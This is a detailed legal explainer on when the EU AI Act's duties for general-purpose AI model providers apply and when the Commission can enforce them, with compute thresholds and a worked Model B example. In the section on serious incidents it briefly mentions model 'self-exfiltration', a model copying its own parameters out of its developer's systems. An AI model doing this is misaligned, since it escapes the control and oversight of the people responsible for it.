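# When the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models apply and when they can be enforced, 2025 to 2027

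## The AI Act, general-purpose models and the dates that matter

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It became law on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Some cover general-purpose AI models, the large models that power chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Companies that supply these models in the EU have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

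### Why models have rules of their own

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning software that a person or an organisation can use. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out four levels of risk for them. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, for example in border control or law enforcement. It requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. It leaves all other systems unregulated, and an estimate made when the Act was proposed put these at 85% of the total.

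That scheme depends on knowing what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model can be used in a tutoring app, a customer-service bot and a tool for summarising court files. A model also needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* (the recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles). The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

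One reason to regulate the model directly is that other companies build products on it. They can't meet their own obligations under the Act unless they know what the model can do and where it fails, and only its supplier can tell them. Copyright is another reason, because developers train these models on vast amounts of text, images and video, much of which may be under copyright. The most capable models may also pose risks that no company building on them can manage.

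The two sets of rules can apply to the same company. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own model must follow the rules for models and any rules that apply to the chatbot as a system.

### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

*Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

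The definition contains no number, so a company could not easily tell from it whether its own model was covered. The Commission supplied a number on 18 July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model counts, as a rule of thumb, if it meets two conditions together:

- its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing work in AI);
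- it can generate language, whether as text, code or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose training compute, the amount of computing work used to train a model, because it is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of training examples, and so reflects both. Recital 98 of the Act already referred to models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, and training such a model takes roughly 10^23 operations. The Commission had consulted on a different value but changed it after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

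Compute is only a proxy for generality, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model trained on broad internet text with 10^24 operations is very likely general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of compute passes both tests but is not general-purpose, because it does only one narrow task. Chess engines and weather models fail the language-or-image condition regardless of compute. A model below the compute threshold is still in scope if, exceptionally, it is competent across a wide range of tasks.

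When the guidelines came out, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the compute condition of more than 10^23 operations, and another 126 that might.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act's additional safety duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that depend on the model. The European Commission counts loss of control over a model among these risks.

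In practice, classification as a general-purpose model with systemic risk also depends mainly on training compute. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is a hundred times the lower threshold of 10^23, which appears only in the guidelines.

The European Commission also counts compute more broadly for the higher threshold. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer discarded. It excludes evaluations and any experiments whose results the developer discarded. Because companies have to estimate the total, sometimes before training starts, the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error.

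A company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. The company can't rely on good safeguards to make its case, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

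The Commission says "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, but the threshold meant to identify such models stays the same until the Commission changes it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) described the figure in April 2026 as a relic of 2023 that tens of models were about to pass, and reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to which the Commission had not committed. If the threshold stays the same while training runs grow, the presumption will cover more and more models that are far from the most advanced, and their suppliers will have to argue case by case that it should not apply.

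### Providers, and what it means to place a model on the market

The duties fall on the provider, which is the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is based. If company A pays company B to build a model and then releases it as its own, A is the provider. A is also the provider if it uploads its model to a repository that company C hosts.

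Most companies that adapt other people's models do not count as providers of those models. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model only when the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet it.

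"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free. The guidelines' examples include offering the model through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), putting it up for download, selling access through a cloud service, and building it into a chatbot or phone app. A model used only inside the company can count only if the company uses it in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights.

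The date a model is placed on the EU market decides which deadline it falls under. Suppose a company released a model in the United States in June 2025 and opened it to customers in the EU that September. Under the AI Act, it placed the model on the market in September, after the duties had begun, so the American release does not give the company extra time to comply.

A developer may supply a model outside the EU to a customer who builds it into a product for sale in the EU. The European Commission considers the model to be placed on the EU market when the product is placed there. The developer is then the model's provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of the model in the EU, in which case the customer is the provider.

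### Who supervises, and which texts bind

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. In the Act, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. National authorities enforce many of the rules on AI systems, but only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers.

The documents commonly cited on those duties differ in legal weight. The articles of the AI Act bind everyone they address, directly and in every member state. So does the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which governs how the Commission runs model evaluations and fining proceedings, is also binding.

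The guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will base enforcement on its own reading, so a provider that departs from that reading will probably have to defend its position.

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Independent experts submitted it to the Commission on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, each with specific measures. Providers that sign and follow the Code have a straightforward way to show that they meet their legal duties. When Radel-Cormann surveyed the new rules in *Early application of the AI Act* (2025), more than 25 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance by other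 means.

### Entry into force and application

A regulation enters into force on the day it becomes part of EU law. Each of its provisions applies from the day that provision takes legal effect, and a company can breach a duty only from that day. The two dates can be the same, but for most of the AI Act's provisions they are different.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty days after its publication. It applies generally from 2 August 2026, but Article 113 sets earlier or later dates for particular parts, as shown in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The chapter on general-purpose models is one of the early parts. Radel-Cormann traces this to Recital 179, where the legislators cited the fast pace of development and adoption. So a company that released a model in the EU in autumn 2024 without any documentation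 did not breach the Act's rules on models, even though the Act was already law. A company that did the same in autumn 2025 was in breach, but the Commission could not yet fine it, because the provision on fines for model providers applies later than the duties.

People often say that a rule "enters into force" when they mean that it starts to apply. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* states that the Act itself came into force on 2 August 2025, a year after it actually did. Even the European Commission writes that obligations for high-risk systems "will enter into force" in December 2027, meaning that they will apply from then.

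The Digital Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It moved several application dates in the AI Act, mainly those for high-risk systems, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Summaries sometimes shorten the cutoff to "before 2025", which wrongly excludes models released between 1 January and 1 August 2025, the last day that qualifies. The 2027 deadline is still in the Act, although the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't list it. The timeline's entry for 2 August 2027 mentions only the test environments, or "regulatory sandboxes", that member states must have running by then.

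| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose AI models apply. |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force and changes some of the Act's later dates. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers apply, including fines. |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans apply to AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. |
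| 2 August 2027 | Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply. |

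## How the Act separates the start of duties from the start of enforcement

Under Article 113, the duties of model providers start in 2025 and their enforcement starts in 2026, though no sentence in it states this. The one-year gap exists because Article 113 makes an exception for the article on fines and leaves the Commission's other powers off the list of provisions that apply early.

### Article 113, clause by clause

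Any provision that Article 113 does not single out takes the general date of 2 August 2026. In the original wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, three exceptions follow:

- Point (a) starts Chapters I and II, the general provisions and the bans, on 2 February 2025.
- Point (b) starts Section 4 of Chapter III, Chapters V, VII and XII, and Article 78 on 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101".
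- Point (c) holds back Article 6(1), one of the two routes by which an AI system counts as high-risk, until 2 August 2027.

The Digital Omnibus changed points (a) and (c) of Article 113 in July 2026, but point (b) is unchanged in the current text on ai-act-law.eu's page, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

Point (b) is the relevant one for general-purpose models because it covers Chapter V, which contains their providers' duties. It also covers Section 4 of Chapter III, on the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and Article 78, on confidentiality, as well as Chapter VII, which sets up the governing bodies, including a board of member-state representatives and a scientific panel of independent experts.

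Point (b) applies Chapter XII, on penalties, from August 2025, except for Article 101, which applies from the general date. The Commission can fine model providers only under Article 101, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it could not fine them from August 2025. The rest of Chapter XII mostly tells member states to write their own rules on penalties for AI systems. It starts early because they had to have those rules ready by August 2026.

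### The powers are in a different chapter

The exception for Article 101 delays only the fines. The Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models and require measures are in Articles 88 to 94. The table of contents beside the European Commission's *Recital 179* lists these articles in Section 5 of Chapter IX, the chapter on market surveillance, not in Chapter V with the duties they enforce. Point (b) brings Chapter V forward to 2 August 2025, but it brings forward only Article 78 from Chapter IX, so the powers start on the general date of 2 August 2026.

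Besides investigative powers, the same section of Chapter IX gives the Commission exclusive competence to enforce Chapter V. It also gives companies that build on a model the right to complain about the model's provider, and allows the scientific panel to send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The provisions that create the panel applied from August 2025, but the provision on its alerts applied only a year later.

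Chapter V itself gives the Commission some powers, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission can designate a model as one with systemic risk, approve a code of practice and update the compute threshold. These powers let it settle who was covered and how a provider could show compliance, but did not let it compel a provider to do so.

Professional readers have made mistakes about this arrangement. In March 2025, Simmons & Simmons noted in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that recent Commission guidelines gave 2 August 2025 as the start date for governance, enforcement and penalties. The firm concluded from Article 113 that the powers over model providers could not apply before 2 August 2026. This was correct, but the firm twice labelled the market surveillance chapter as Chapter VII, an error that matters because Article 113(b) does bring Chapter VII forward. Deloitte Legal wrote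 in *Second AI Act Milestone as of August 2025 & Codes of Practice* that the provisions on enforcement and sanctions had "full applicability" from August 2025, which was wrong for model providers. Radel-Cormann noted the exception for Article 101 but described Chapter VII as the chapter on the EU database of high-risk systems, which is Chapter VIII.

By July 2025, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) had correctly given 2026 as the year the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules for new models.

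### The stated reason for the early duties

Recital 179 explains the early duties in only half a sentence, citing the fast pace of development and adoption. It adds that codes of practice should be ready by 2 May 2025 so that providers can demonstrate compliance on time. It also covers the early dates for the governing bodies, which had to be working before August 2026, and for member states to have their penalty rules in place. It does not mention Article 101 or the powers in Chapter IX.

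The legislators said more about the bans on certain AI practices, which also applied before anyone could enforce them. They accepted that the bans would take full effect only once governance and enforcement were in place, but still wanted them to apply early, partly "to have an effect on other procedures, such as in civil law". A court hearing a private dispute can take account of a legal duty even if no regulator can yet punish a breach.

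The recital makes this argument only for the bans, but the same reasoning could extend to model providers. A company that had licensed a model and received no usable documentation might have cited the provider's legal duty in a contract dispute in early 2026.

### How the dates came about

The Act's dates were staggered from the beginning. The Commission's proposal of April 2021, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models, would have applied generally 24 months after entry into force. The provisions on governance and on certifying bodies would have applied after three months. The article on penalties would have applied after twelve, a year before most of the duties it backed. In the final Act, the duties of model providers apply before the penalties for breaching them.

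In May 2022 France held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. In the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), the presidency proposed lengthening the general period to 36 months and the governance period to twelve. It left the period for the article on penalties at twelve months. The presidency wanted to give member states more time to prepare and companies more time to adapt, and cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as its model. Several governments had also raised concerns about setting up the governance structure in time.

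The Council of the EU and the European Parliament then took different approaches to general-purpose AI. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Council took the position that some of the requirements for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and adopted a further legal act specifying how they applied. The start of the duties would therefore have depended on when the Commission finished this work.

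Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, put requirements for "foundation models" directly in the law. A presidency note from November 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), proposed a compromise in which the Act would set a limited number of duties for models, codes of practice would fill in the detail, and a new AI Office would enforce them. Because the Act would contain the duties, it also had to set a date for them to start.

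Negotiators reached a political agreement at their final session, from 6 to 8 December 2023. The following month, the presidency presented the result to the member states' ambassadors in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Most of the Act would apply after 24 months, and the bans after six. The provisions on certifying bodies, governance, general-purpose models, confidentiality and penalties would apply after twelve months. The duties for models thus joined an existing twelve-month group for governance and penalties.

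The same note drew the ambassadors' attention to an "additional grace period" for model providers, who would face no fines in the first year the rules applied. According to the draft article on fines, the delay was meant "to allow providers sufficient time to adapt". The final Act moved the delay to Article 113, as the exception for Article 101, and omitted the explanation.

The note gives a reason for delaying the fines but none for delaying the Commission's powers. In the agreed text, the duties were in Title VIIIa and the powers in Title VIII, and the list of early provisions included only Title VIIIa. The presidency's summary for the ambassadors stated when the rules and the fines would start, but not that the Commission would also have to wait a year before it could demand a document.

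The delay of the powers may therefore have been a side effect of where the drafters put them. Two details suggest that it was deliberate, or at least that the drafters noticed it:

- Under the January 2024 text, a request for information had to state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Such a request would have made little sense in a year without fines.
- Confidentiality had originally shared a title with penalties, which had an early date. In the final numbering it became Article 78, in Chapter IX, and the drafters named it separately in point (b) to keep its date. They were probably aware that they were leaving Articles 88 to 94 behind.

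Neither detail proves intent. The legal effect is the same either way.

### The case for a year without sanctions

The negotiators argued that providers needed time to adapt, and the late arrival of the code of practice strengthened that argument. Recital 179 allowed three months between the code and the start of the duties, but the code came out ten weeks late, which left providers 23 days. The Commission confirmed its approval of the code on 1 August, one day before the duties began, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025). Its guidelines on who was covered had appeared only two weeks earlier. A fine in the autumn of 2025 would have punished a company for not yet following guidance it had barely had time to read. The delay can't have been the reason fines start later than the duties, though, since negotiators agreed on the later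 fines in December 2023.

The regulator was also new. Simmons & Simmons called the later start of the enforcement powers "unsurprising", because the legislators wanted the governing bodies in place before the Act applied generally. In August 2025 those bodies were still incomplete. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog of the law firm DLA Piper, reported that the scientific panel was behind schedule and that the Commission was accepting applications from experts until 14 September. The Commission also had no rules of procedure for model evaluations and fines until 2026. If its powers had started in August 2025, it could not have used all of them immediately.

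DLA Piper's lawyers described the postponement of the fines as aligning them with the enforcement powers. There is a practical argument for giving both the same date. Article 101 covers refusals to answer a request or give access to a model, as well as breaches of the duties themselves. If the powers had started without the fines, the Commission could have demanded documents but could not have fined a company that refused. Fines without the powers would have let it punish a breach visible from outside, such as a missing public summary of training data, but not force a provider to hand over evidence of less obvious breaches.

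### The case against it

Both law firms complained about uncertainty, and Simmons & Simmons asked the AI Office to clarify when investigations and penalties could begin. Neither objected to the gap itself, but there is an objection in principle. When a law binds companies before anyone can enforce it, those that comply bear costs that those ignoring it avoid. A provider that spent the autumn of 2025 documenting its model and testing it for systemic risks was competing with others that could postpone the work. The risks of postponing were damage to reputation, private lawsuits and any action the Commission might take after August 2026.

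The legislators started the duties before 2026 because models develop quickly, which also seems to be a reason not to delay enforcement. A provider could have released a model in September 2025 and replaced it the following spring, before the Commission had any power to examine it.

Providers' need for time to adapt justifies delaying fines much better than it justifies delaying the power to request information. A request for documents is not a penalty, and the Commission would have learned from the first year's answers which duties providers were struggling with. The legislators could have let the Commission request information from August 2025 and impose fines from August 2026, which would have met the one reason they recorded for the later fines. They would have had to drop the requirement that every request mention fines, and the Commission could not have punished a refusal in the first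 year. But a provider that refused would still have been breaking a specific legal obligation. In the actual first year, a provider could lawfully decline a request that only the powers in Chapter IX would have made binding.

Starting the duties and their enforcement together in August 2026 would have avoided the gap, but it would have delayed the duties for models released before then. The agreement of December 2023 gave providers of existing models two years to comply, counted from the date the model rules began to apply. With a start in August 2026, a model released in March 2026 would have counted as an existing one, and its provider would have had until August 2028 to comply. Under the Act as adopted, the duties applied to that model from the day of its release.

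## What providers have had to do since 2 August 2025

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has four main duties under Article 53 of the AI Act, and Article 54 adds another for providers based outside the EU. Providers must meet most of these duties when they place the model on the EU market. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Articles 52 and 55, some of which start while the model is still in training.

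### Duties for all models

A provider must write and keep up to date technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, its training and testing, the data, and the computing resources and energy used in training. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, but doesn't have to file it anywhere. National authorities that need it can have the AI Office request it for them, according to the European Commission.

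Providers must give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. It describes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, integration requirements, and the sources of its training data. Providers may protect their trade secrets, but the documentation must still enable customers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The Commission expects providers to offer this information without waiting for a request. Signatories to the Code of Practice also publish contact details so that customers can request it.

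The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse large amounts of material by computer (text and data mining), unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. The policy must include a way to identify and respect these reservations. The law firm Steptoe explains that signatories of the Code promise to copy only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web, and to give rightsholders somewhere to complain.

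Article 53 sets no date by which a provider must have a copyright policy. The European Commission wants providers to apply the policy throughout a model's lifecycle, which it considers to begin with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. But developers gather most of their training data before that run, and a policy adopted once training starts can't undo the copying of works whose owners had opted out. In practice, a provider needs the policy when it starts collecting data.

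The last of the four duties is to publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. The template has three parts:

- general information about the provider, the model and the size and type of the training data;
- a list of data sources, including the main datasets and the top domain names from which the provider scraped data;
- an account of how the provider processed the data, including what it did about copyright and illegal content.

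Steptoe describes the training data summary as intended to be comprehensive but not technically detailed. It is mainly for people with a legal interest in the data, such as authors who want to know whether a company trained on their work. The summary covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and providers should post it somewhere visible on their websites.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing the model on the market. The representative must give the AI Office a copy of the mandate on request (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring compliance "from day one" for models released after 2 August 2025. On that reading, the two sets of documentation and the summary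 must exist on release day.

The Commission treats a model as the same model from pre-training through release and use, even if its provider keeps training or fine-tuning it. The provider therefore updates its existing documentation with each change. If another company changes the model enough to become a provider itself, that company's documentation, copyright policy and summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it.

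### What open-source models escape

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) reveals little about its training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

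The conditions are stricter than the common use of "open-source" suggests. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. A licence that allows only research use does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users. The provider also can't make money from access to the model, though it can charge for optional support. The Commission treats a provider as making money if it hosts the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements, or if it collects users' personal data for any purpose other than the model's security.

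A provider can rely on the exemption only if these conditions hold at release. A company that publishes its weights in the EU under a research-only licence needs the full documentation that day.

### Notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk

The Act's only fixed deadline in this area is for notification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must tell the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will. In practice the threshold is 10^25 operations.

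The second trigger usually comes first. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* argues that developers can know in advance that a large training run will pass the threshold, because they allocate computing resources before it starts. The Commission's guidelines therefore say that a provider should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the provider should keep tracking compute throughout the model's development, because later training can push the total over the threshold. A notification can therefore fall due months before a model's release or, less often, after it.

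In the notification, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it arrived at the number. A provider that wants to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced must do so in the same notification, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider.

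If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway, and in the Commission's view the extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Failing to notify can also lead to a fine. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

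Early notification does not quite fit the Act's definition of a provider, because a company planning a training run has not yet placed that model on the market. When the Commission discusses models still in training, it addresses companies that intend to release them. A company that trains a large model purely for research and later decides to sell it would presumably have to notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines cover this case directly.

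### Safety duties that start before release

Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
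- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models these duties covered in mid-2025.

The duties apply once a model meets the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which a large training run can reach well before it ends. The Commission also expects providers to assess and reduce risks continuously from the start of pre-training. A company that knows its run will pass the threshold has little to gain by waiting until then to comply.

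Some of the work is only useful before release. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, lists measures that signatories of the Code can take, including filtering the training data, staging access to the model, and protecting unreleased parameters against intruders and insiders. If a developer filters the data after training, it has to train the model again. Someone who steals the weights before release has the model whether or not the provider releases it. If the provider publishes the weights for download, it can't take them back when a later test finds something alarming.

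The Commission's interpretation of "serious incident" also covers some events during training. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems. Either could happen before any customer has used the model. The other incidents are those the Act lists for AI systems, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and most of these would happen after release. The Act does not specify how many days providers have to report any of these incidents.

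Companies that follow the Code send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report describes the model and how the company assessed and mitigated its risks. The company also writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages systemic risk in general. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's risk process applies again before a significant update to a model already on the market.

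Companies that have not signed the Code must tell the AI Office what they are doing instead. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares their measures with the Code's. Signatories and non-signatories submit documents, notifications and incident reports through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### How late the supporting documents came

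The duties were public from the summer of 2024, but the documents explaining how to meet them arrived almost together, a year later.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days left before 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | The Act's target date for the Code of Practice | 92 |
| 10 July | Independent experts submit the Code to the Commission | 23 |
| 18 July | The Commission publishes its guidelines | 15 |
| 24 July | The Commission publishes the template for the training summary | 9 |
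| 1 August | The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorse the Code | 1 |

The template gave providers the least time to prepare, and unlike the Code and the guidelines it is mandatory, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page confirms. A company planning a release in early August had nine days to fit its records to the final version of the form. That was very little time to reconstruct the list of top scraped domains if nobody had tracked them during data collection.

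The Commission's April draft of the guidelines set the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 operations, and the final version raised it to 10^23, as Freshfields noted. The final version came out two weeks before the duties began, so a small developer with a model between the two figures could have spent the spring preparing for duties it probably didn't have.

The delay did less harm to the rest of the work. Annexes to the Act already listed the minimum contents of both sets of documentation, so companies could have started writing them in 2024. Providers had commented on several drafts of the Code, so the final version can't have surprised those that took part. Companies that had stayed out were worse off, and the formal endorsement came too late for any company to plan around. If the experts had not finished the Code by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed common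 rules on all providers instead.

### Models already in training on 2 August 2025

When the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, developers had already designed many unreleased models, collected their data and sometimes finished training them. A model trained in spring 2025 and released that autumn still counted as new, so its provider did not get the two extra years given for models released before that August.

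In its guidelines, the Commission asked companies in this position to tell the AI Office how and when they would take the necessary steps if they had trained a model, were training one or planned to, and expected difficulty in complying. For models with systemic risk, the Commission also expected a notification within two weeks of 2 August 2025 (by 16 August). This covered planned training runs as well, though the Commission did not say how firm a plan had to be. A company with a signed contract for computing capacity would clearly have had to notify, but it is much less clear whether a company with a tentative roadmap for 2026 had to.

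The Commission promised particular consideration to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk before that date. They had no safety process to adapt, and the Commission did not want the new rules to delay their first release. It also said it would take into account that few outside organisations could yet evaluate such models, and that those organisations might at first use inconsistent methods.

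One gap in these allowances is hard to justify. The Commission says that providers of older models need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" data when that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they explain this publicly. It doesn't say the same about a model that finished training in July 2025 and was released in September, even though that model's training data was just as fixed and its developer may have collected the data without knowing what the summary template would contain. Such a developer could only contact the AI Office and hope it would take this into account.

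### An example: Model B

Suppose an American company that has signed the Code releases a language model, Model B, in the EU on 15 October 2025. Pre-training ran from 1 May to 31 August 2025, so Model B was in training when the duties began.

For many language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The Commission's guidelines give this as a formula:

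compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Model B has 400 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be between about 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25. Even the low end is about 2.5 times the threshold. Fine-tuning and any private synthetic data would add to the total.

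The company could check the result using the other method in the guidelines, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Around 7,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and running at half that speed for those four months, would perform about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, which is close enough to the first estimate.

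At a steady pace, Model B passed 10^25 after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through its training. That was in early June, when the company owed nothing under the model rules because they did not yet apply. It owed the following from August:

| Date | What the company owed for Model B |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Risk assessment and mitigation, model evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity (Article 55); a copyright policy, if the Commission is right about the lifecycle (Article 53) |
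| 16 August 2025 | Notification to the Commission, at the latest (Article 52) |
| Before release on 15 October 2025 | An EU representative with a written mandate (Article 54); a Model Report to the AI Office, under the Code |
| 15 October 2025 | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, and a public training summary (Article 53) |
| After 15 October 2025 | Updated documentation, continued risk assessment and security, and prompt reports of any serious incident |

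The company therefore had to notify the Commission two months before anyone in the EU could use Model B, and had to secure the model while it was still changing. If the company had planned the same run for January 2026, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of making its estimate, possibly before training began.

Suppose the company trains Model B on another 2 trillion tokens in March 2026 to improve its coding. This adds about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, for a total of roughly 4.1 × 10^25. The Commission considers the result the same model, so the company revises its documentation and, if the update is significant, repeats the Code's risk process before releasing the update. If a customer did the same training itself, it would use only 13% of the original compute, well below the one-third mark, so the customer would not normally become a provider. The customer would reach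 that mark by training Model B on about 5 trillion tokens, and would then have to notify the Commission itself.

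## The first year: supervision without enforcement powers

From 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026, the AI Office supervised companies that it could neither fine nor compel to answer questions. It relied on informal talks, the documents that Chapter V of the Act required from providers, and the prospect of gaining enforcement powers in August 2026. Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code of Practice, but seven months into this period, outside researchers still could not find a proper training summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

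### What the AI Office promised

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said that the AI Office would take a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". The Office encouraged companies to cooperate with it informally while training a model, so that they could comply more easily and release the model on time. It expected every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether or not the provider had signed the Code.

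Signatories could expect the most help. The Office would work closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission also explained how it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything in the Code, but it did so in three sets of questions and answers that don't quite match:

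- In its answers on the Code, the European Commission wrote that the Office would consider such companies to be acting in good faith. The Office would not treat them as having broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act".
- In its answers on the guidelines, the European Commission repeated the assurance about good faith and the Code but left out the sentence about the Act.
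- In its answers on signing, the European Commission wrote only that the Office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments". It gave the Code's cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time.

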